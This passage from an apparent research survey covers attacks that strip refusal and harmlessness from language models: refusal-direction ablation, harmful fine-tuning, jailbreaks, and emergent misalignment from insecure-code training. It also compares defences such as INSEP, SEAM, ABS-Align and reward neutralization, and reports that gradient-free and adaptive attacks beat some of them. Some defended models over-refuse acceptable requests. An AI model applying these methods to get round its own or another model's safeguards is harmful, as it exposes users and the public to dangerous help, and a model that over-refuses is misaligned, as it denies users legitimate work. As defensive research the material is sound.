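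The 7% can't be compared with the 6% or the 20%, because the questions were different. The two kinds of model differ in where their bad answers occur. The insecure-code model gives malicious answers to people who asked for nothing harmful, while the helpful-only model goes wrong mainly where a harmless model would have held back.

This contrast makes sense given what each kind of training rewards. When a user asks for working code and gets code with a hidden security hole, the answer is unhelpful, dishonest and harmful. Training on thousands of such answers works against all three values, so it would be surprising if only one of them weakened. Training on answers that comply with dangerous requests lowers harmlessness but still rewards the model for doing what the user wants.

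A control from the original study supports this reading. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same vulnerable code, but had the user request it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), although the model learned to write nearly identical text. An attack that teaches compliance is therefore more likely to be selective than one that teaches a model to betray its users.

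Safety training apparently does little to prevent this kind of spread. When OpenAI fine-tuned the helpful-only model on incorrect answers, the model became about as broadly misaligned as safety-trained models did. A model can also lack harmlessness without being generally malicious. Both findings fit the view that refusing harmful requests and being well-disposed towards the user are at least partly separate. This evidence is less direct than evidence from an attacked model would be, because nobody removed harmlessness from the helpful-only model.

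Any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little, so *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* isolates the effect of insecure code by measuring the difference between a model trained on it and the same model trained on secure code. In one example, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed a sentence about a conflict with someone. The version trained on secure code suggested ending the friendship, and the version trained on insecure code suggested confronting the person with a gun.

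The effect is also far from universal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, training on insecure code produced the effect only in the versions specialized for programming. Much of the evidence on removing harmlessness comes from these two families, so the lack of obvious malice in attacked Llama and Qwen models may not hold for other models.

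Recent work uses personas, the characters a model can adopt when it writes, to explain how misalignment spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that fine-tuning on bad data from four unrelated subjects relied on the same small set of directions in the model's activations, which existed before fine-tuning. Erasing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

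Removing and adding the same directions had opposite effects, which is good evidence that they carry the misalignment. But the intervention had to act on the activations during training. When the researchers erased the directions from the weight updates instead, misalignment stayed at 26.6%, and editing the weights after training left the disposition in place. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse, presumably because a model is more likely to learn a fault as part of its character when the fault appears in several subjects rather than one.

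Training also has wider side effects when a model learns in something close to its normal voice than when it learns as an unusual character. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes experiments in which a model learned a behaviour while playing a role, such as a playful mentor or a competitor. The gap is the difference between how common the behaviour was in the role and outside it. For a habit of gaming the reward, the gap was 18.5 points for the mentor and 34.6 for the competitor. When the models had first learned to write in the role much as they normally would, these gaps shrank to −0.1 and 2.0 points. The gap shrank, to varying degrees, in all nine conditions.

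### Willing but not more competent

A model that has stopped refusing may still do the harmful task badly. Most attacks are designed only to make the model attempt it. For attacks that don't change the model's weights, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse), the usual measure of lost competence is the "jailbreak tax".

It is difficult to grade instructions for a weapon, and few people should try. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by training models to refuse harmless subjects with known answers, such as biology and mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. They define the tax as

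$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{original}}},$$

where $A_{\text{original}}$ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse and $A_{\text{jailbroken}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. Questions that the model still refuses do not count, so the tax measures competence separately from willingness.

The researchers tested eight kinds of attack, and the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems, and a tax of 92% would reduce that to less than 8%. The most damaging attacks used another language model to rewrite the request, even though the researchers told that model not to alter the question itself. An attack's success at getting answers was a poor guide to whether the answers were right. The researchers also reworded mathematics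 problems to sound criminal, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused them because of its real safety training. Several attacks got past these refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

A jailbreak doesn't change a model's weights, so this loss doesn't show that harmlessness and competence depend on the same parts of the model. The model still has the ability, but the convoluted prompt interferes with it. Fine-tuning the models to answer questions on the forbidden subjects again reduced their accuracy only slightly, as did an attack that showed the model many examples of compliance. Those results suggest that harmlessness can be removed without much loss of competence, but the refusals in these models were shallow and had only just been added. Harmlessness that a developer has built up over several stages of training may be harder to remove.

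Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost about as much capability as smaller ones when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that more capable models lost less. They tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, and the average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned at length. Many of these jailbreaks disguised the text of the request, and the weaker models often failed to understand it, which helps explain why capability mattered more here than in the earlier study. Performance fell more on tasks that required reasoning than on tasks that required recall. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

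Attacks that change the model itself raise the same issue. The security experiment that Young cites, from *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026), tested whether removing refusals would make models more useful for legitimate security work, such as repairing vulnerable code. The table gives averages for three small Qwen2.5 models. Unsafe compliance is the share of ten unrelated misuse requests that a model answered with something resembling a procedure.

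| Change to the model | Security score | Security tasks refused | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction erased | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Random direction erased | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless general tasks | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

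The small gain in the security score is about what one would expect if the edited models attempted a few more tasks but were no better at them. If a refused task scores zero, the original models averaged $0.46/0.83\approx0.55$ on the tasks they attempted, and the edited models averaged $0.50/0.89\approx0.56$. The original models refused only 17% of the security tasks, so removing every refusal could by itself have raised the score to about 0.55 at most. Fine-tuning on similar security tasks raised it to 0.87, so those models learned something about the tasks, or at least about the kind of answer that scores well.

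The rise in unsafe compliance is based on only 30 responses, from three models given ten requests each. Unsafe responses rose from 3 (a rate of 0.10) to 14. Erasing a random direction had no such effect, which suggests that the refusal direction was responsible. But erasing four directions associated with refusal left unsafe compliance at 0.10, and it is unclear why a broader edit would be safer. In a pilot with fewer prompts, erasing the refusal direction lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models by between 8 and 12 points, so it is uncertain even whether the edit raises or lowers competence. The most robust finding may be that fine-tuning on general tasks, the harmless control, tripled unsafe compliance. Guo and colleagues likewise found that harmless data could weaken refusals.

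A model can become more willing to pursue harmful goals but less able to achieve them. Halloran had each of his models try to talk another model into fulfilling 200 harmful goals. The reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 64.6% of the time before any attack. Fine-tuning halved its refusals, but its success rate fell to 35.2%. Ablation removed slightly fewer refusals and raised the success rate to 70.4%. Across all six models and two targets, ablation increased success in all 12 comparisons, while fine-tuning reduced it in six. Halloran describes the ablated models as more capable, but some of the increase must come from their attempting goals they had previously refused.

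Ablating a model's refusal direction may not make it comply with every harmful request either. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) reports that in some models, refusals fell steadily as ablation grew stronger, while MMLU scores barely changed. But the edited models mainly answered requests like those used to find the refusal direction, and did not comply with every task in the same field. Counting refusals only on similar prompts can therefore exaggerate how much harmlessness an attacker has removed.

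The gap between words and actions also appears in agents, models that can act by calling software tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested ablated models on 200 harmful requests with tools available. In Command-R-7B, ablation raised the share of requests that led to an unsafe tool call only from 12% to 18%. The model made more tool calls of every kind, and a smaller proportion were unsafe (78%, down from 89%). An ablated Gemma model wrote degenerate text, so any drop in its unsafe calls reflected a collapse in ability, which researchers could have mistaken for safety if they had counted only harmful actions.

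### What a helpfulness reward model would miss

Scores from a helpfulness reward model should reveal the worst of this damage, because they would be low for degenerate text and for answers that continue a story instead of doing what the user asked. The smaller side effects of ablation would be much harder to detect, because the model still answers fluently and does what users ask.

False information is the clearest example. A reward model often can't check a claim, so a model that guesses where it used to express doubt could score higher after an attack. Too much optimism about business plans could also raise the score, since people may like encouraging answers. A reward model could in principle detect a factual error in a summary, because the request includes the source, but it would have to compare the summary with the source line by line.

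Tanwar and Atanasova's results on adversarial instructions suggest that failures to follow an instruction exactly may also go unnoticed. IFEval detects such failures better because a program checks each requirement, such as a word limit.

An average score could fail to show emergent misalignment. If 6% of a model's answers became malicious and each scored 3 points lower, the mean would fall by only 0.18, which is within a margin of 0.2. Typical test prompts might not produce the malicious answers at all, because requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas leave little room for hostility toward people.

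A drop in over-refusal can raise the score and hide such losses, but the size of this gain is uncertain. Joad and colleagues report almost no refusals of acceptable prompts after ablation. However, they had chosen prompts that their Gemma model already answered, so its over-refusal on those prompts could not fall.

The reward model's score may not reflect whether help with a harmful request would work. A jailbroken model that confidently explains a wrong solution could outscore one that gives a brief correct answer. The problem is more basic for agents, because a model can write a polite, sensible reply while the accompanying tool call deletes the user's files.

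## Making harmlessness hard to remove without losing usefulness

Developers can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, so they have to build in any protection for harmlessness beforehand. Halloran found that fine-tuning an ablated model on ordinary data can partly restore its safety, but attackers have no reason to do this to their own copies.

If a model used the same parts to refuse and to help, any edit that removed one would damage the other. Some defences therefore spread refusal more widely through the model, and others ruin the model if someone retrains it to be harmful. A more recent idea is to let attackers remove refusal but make the harmful answers they get unreliable.

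### Spreading refusal more widely

Chat models usually refuse in a few stock phrases. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspect that this habit concentrates refusal in one direction, which makes it easy to find and erase. They fine-tuned three small chat models on 4,289 harmful prompts paired with extended refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, decline the request and explain the ethical reasons. They added 5,711 ordinary examples to preserve usefulness. Then they estimated a new refusal direction for each model and erased it.

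| Model | Refusals after ablation: ordinary | Extended | MMLU change from ablation: ordinary | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | −0.7 | −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | −1.3 | −5.2 |

Ablation lowered the refusal rates of the extended-refusal models by at most 9.1 points, compared with about 80 points for the ordinary versions. It also did more damage to general knowledge in two of the extended-refusal models. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more intertwined with the rest of the model. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model doesn't fit this explanation as well, because it kept both its refusals and its knowledge. The edit seems to have missed most of what produces refusals in that model.

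The other directions the researchers tried provide better evidence for the explanation. Those that removed more refusals also tended to lower MMLU scores and raise perplexity, which is the trade-off a defender wants to impose.

The refusal rates may be somewhat too high, because the judge checked only whether each response was safe, and a garbled response can be counted as safe. About 11% of the ablated Llama model's responses were incoherent. The study also did not test over-refusal.

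Another approach is to erase the refusal direction during training, so the model must learn to refuse without it. Young cites two such methods. ReFAT cut the success rate of an ablation attack on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%, and DeepRefusal, which erases the direction at random during fine-tuning, cut attack success by about 95%.

This kind of training can make a model refuse too much. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, re-tested DeepRefusal on Llama-3-8B. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer). After ablation, the defended model scored 0.07 and the undefended one 0.75. But the defended model also refused 48% of acceptable requests that merely sound dangerous, up from 5%, even though its training data had included such requests.

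Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's own method, ABS-Align, works on neurons instead of directions. It finds the neurons whose activity differs most between harmful requests and harmless ones with similar wording. It then switches these neurons off in stages, starting with the most important, while preference training teaches the model to keep refusing without them. At the end it switches them back on, so the model has both its original safety mechanism and whatever the training built elsewhere.

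The table shows harm scores and over-refusal rates with and without the defence. ABS-Align did not use the neuron-removal attack to find its neurons.

| Model | Harm after ablation | Harm after neuron removal | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 → 0.08 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 2% → 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 → 0.05 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 5% → 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 → 0.30 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 4% → 4% |
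| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 → 0.09 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 3% → 1% |

Two controls show that the staged removal matters. Against the attack that ABS-Align used to find its neurons, the undefended Gemma model scored 0.71 and the defended one 0.23. The same preference training without switching off any neurons reduced the score only to 0.52, and switching off random neurons reduced it to 0.50.

The over-refusal figures are encouraging but weak evidence. They come from only 100 prompts, so an observed rate of 1% is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The researchers took these prompts from XSTest, a set of 250 acceptable requests, and used the other 150 in training, so the defended models may over-refuse more often on requests of a different style.

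As a side effect, ABS-Align raised TruthfulQA scores by 9 to 14 points, while MMLU scores changed by between −3.2 and +0.7. The rise in TruthfulQA scores shows that retraining refusal can also affect other values, such as truthfulness. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran these benchmarks on the defended models before any attack, so the results don't show whether an attacker who removed the refusals would also lose usefulness. They did not consider attacks by fine-tuning.

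### How the defences did against other attacks

Developers often test a defence against the attack they designed it to stop. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared seven defences, including their own, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using five attacks, four of which edit the weights.

Their method, INSEP, tries to make the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction uninformative. It measures how well the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separate along that direction:

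$$d=\frac{(\text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}-\text{mean}_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{variance}_{\text{harmful}}+\text{variance}_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

When each variance is 1, $d$ is 8 if the means are 4 apart and about 0.13 if they are 0.5 apart. In the second case, erasing the direction removes little of what distinguishes the groups. Training lowers $d$ while other loss terms preserve the model's refusals and ordinary answers, so refusal has to depend on something the attacker's estimate does not capture.

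The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The tuned attack searches automatically for the most effective version of the edit. Representation rerouting (RR) diverts the internal activations that lead to harmful answers.

| Defence | Harm: ablation | Harm: tuned attack | Over-refusal | Coherent responses | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 5.1% | 99.0% | 78.2% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 6.4% | 100.0% | 78.3% |
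| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 5.8% | 97.8% | 77.7% |
| RR | 0.80 | 0.91 | 5.0% | 99.0% | 78.5% |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 3.9% | 98.7% | 78.2% |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 33.0% | 53.8% | 66.3% |

ART, which trains against a simulated ablation at the most vulnerable layer, did well against ordinary ablation but much worse against the tuned attack. RR did not protect this model from either. In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's tests on Llama-3-8B, RR reduced harm after ablation from 0.75 to 0.24, but only from 0.84 to 0.79 after neuron removal. Whether a defence works can therefore depend on both the model and the attack.

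AMRA has the lowest harm scores in the table, but nearly half of its responses were incoherent. To avoid rewarding this, Brugere and colleagues multiply three numbers: one minus the average harm, the worst of three measures of response quality, and the share of MMLU accuracy that remains. AMRA's combined score is about 0.42, lower than the undefended model's 0.47. On the smallest Llama model, another method, LAT, reduced average harm to 0.003, but the model refused 86% of acceptable requests.

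AMRA hides the refusal signal by replacing it with random substitutes that later layers learn to recognise. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) reports that this increased refusals after ablation by only 2.2 points on Llama-3-8B, and by 14.7 points on Gemma-2-9B with a greater loss of usefulness. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) instead plants a strong false signal for the attacker to erase, without fine-tuning the base model. Young reports that it cut one attack's success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 88.7% to 18%. But *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that an attacker can raise the success rate back to 65% by adapting their estimate of the refusal signal to the defence.

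Brugere and colleagues' comparison independently tests the six defences they did not design, but it may be a little unfair to those defences. The researchers ran each one with its published settings, which may not suit a new model, and a search for better settings raised some combined scores by as much as 0.32. INSEP had the highest combined score on all eight models, but no outside group produced those results. The attacks mostly used prompts that overlapped with INSEP's training data, and none included a new search for the best direction in the defended model. The comparison does not cover fine-tuning attacks or ABS-Align.

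### Making harmful retraining damage the model

Fine-tuning can restore compliance even if no one has identified the refusal direction, so a model that resists ablation may still be easy to retrain. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson and colleagues aimed to release models that people could adapt to legitimate tasks but not to a chosen harmful one, a goal they called task blocking. Their algorithm simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and searches for weights from which that fine-tuning makes little progress. They tested it on a language model, with extracting demographic information about people as the harmful task.

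Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, go further and try to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability. Training follows a gradient, which gives the direction in which the error on some data rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Write $g_h$ for the gradient on harmful examples, $g_b$ for the gradient on ordinary ones, and $\eta$ for the size of a step. One small step of harmful fine-tuning changes the error on ordinary tasks by about

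$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\; g_h\cdot g_b.$$

SEAM trains the model until the gradients of its error on harmful tasks and its error on ordinary tasks point in opposing directions, so that harmful fine-tuning worsens ordinary performance. If the gradients pointed in similar directions, harmful fine-tuning would improve it. With gradients of length one and a cosine of −0.5, each step that reduces the harmful error by 0.01 raises the ordinary error by 0.005. SEAM also makes the model worse at producing harmful answers before the attack starts, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to ordinary performance.

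In tests on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the models trained with SEAM stayed mostly harmless under weak attacks. They became unusable under stronger attacks, which used more data or larger steps. SEAM comes closer than the other defences to making usefulness depend on harmlessness.

Judging by the formula, a model designed to break under harmful fine-tuning should usually still work for honest users who fine-tune it. A step of ordinary fine-tuning lowers the error on ordinary data, and because the gradients for ordinary and harmful data oppose each other, it also makes the model slightly worse at producing harmful answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on film reviews, news articles, school mathematics and general instructions, and report that the models still learned well.

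None of these tasks uses data that resembles harmful material, however. A hospital might fine-tune a model on text about poisons, or a security company on malicious code, and the gradient for such data could partly match $g_h$. The model might then lose general ability even though nobody meant any harm. The formula also holds only for small steps near the released weights, because the gradients change as the weights change.

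The trap works only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient. Russinovich reports that gradient-free attacks have broken both SEAM and an earlier defence against retraining, TAR, while preserving capability. Young cites a similar failure among defences designed to resist fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, a search over ablations succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against these defences and 99% of the time without a defence.

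Several newer methods share SEAM's aim. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to repeat a fixed token. SDD makes high-quality answers less likely as harmful fine-tuning proceeds. Token Buncher, from 2026, applies the idea to harmful reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also allows a gentler defence, because it learns from differences in reward. If every response to a prompt gets the same reward $c$, the factor $\exp(c/\beta)$ in the reweighting formula cancels, and training changes nothing. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) uses this idea in a method called reward neutralization, which trains models to answer dangerous requests with very short refusals that contain no details, so that an attacker's reward function scores them all about the same.

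Cao attacked three models with 200 steps of reinforcement learning and scored their responses to 20 new prompts in each of two harmful subjects. On a scale from 0 to 10, the ordinary models reached harm scores of 7.3 to 9.0, while the defended ones stayed between 0 and 2.0. The protection lasts only as long as the model almost never complies. If it complied once in 10,000 responses, about one in 600 batches of 16 responses would contain a harmful answer to reward. Cao did not test supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't require the model to comply by chance because the attacker supplies the answers.

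The study also did not measure helpfulness or over-refusal, and some of the low harm scores may come from damage to the model. After 185 steps, one defended model answered a dangerous request with "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved," which is harmless but not a normal refusal.

Reward neutralization also conflicts with extended refusal. Cao penalizes explanations in refusals because they give an attacker something to reward, while Abu Shairah and colleagues add them because short, uniform refusals are easy to erase. Either defense could therefore make a model more vulnerable to the attack that the other is meant to resist. Very short refusals also don't provide the indirect help that a good refusal can offer.

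### Letting refusal go but spoiling the harmful answers

A model gives harmful help only if it attempts a harmful request and succeeds. Most defences try to make attempts rare. Russinovich assumes that the attacker will remove refusal, and tries to make success less likely instead. His method trains a model so that, if someone ablates its refusal, it gives fluent, confident answers with a critical error, such as a wrong quantity or a missing essential step.

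Training applies a simulated ablation and teaches the model to give false answers only in that state. Separate loss terms keep the unattacked model's refusals and ordinary answers close to the original model's. In a test with a harmless marker phrase, Qwen3-14B trained under simulated ablation produced the phrase in 0.55% of responses before an attack and 99.98% after one. With ordinary training, it produced the phrase in 78.31% of responses before an attack and 0.14% after.

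Russinovich tested the defence on eight models, using dangerous chemical and biological requests that were not in their training data. Seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After a fresh ablation, 51% to 90% of their answers contained an error that a judge considered fatal to the procedure. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for ablated models without the defence.

An attacker can ask the same question many times. If 70% of answers were fatally flawed and the errors were independent, at least one of ten answers would have no fatal flaw 97% of the time, but the attacker would still have to recognize it. On Qwen3-14B, combining 64 answers by majority vote gave a fully correct procedure for 8.3% of prompts. An attacker who could check every proposed detail would get one for 41.7% of prompts. Some of the other models, including Qwen3.5-27B, produced considerably more correct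 information.

The defence fails if the original model is already public, because an attacker can use that one instead. It also doesn't protect against jailbreaks, since they leave the weights unchanged and the model can still give the right answers. A wrong procedure can itself be dangerous, and Russinovich writes that using the defence safely would require closer control over the false content than he achieved. Someone who ablates a model for legitimate research on toxic substances could also receive false answers without warning.

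The false answers would be hard to detect with the usual measurements. Refusal counts would make the attack look successful, and a helpfulness reward model could give high scores to fluent answers with one wrong number. Multiple-choice tests might not detect the false answers either, because the defence leaves the model's knowledge in place and changes only what it writes. Russinovich used a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge as a control and expected the defence to leave the model's score unchanged.
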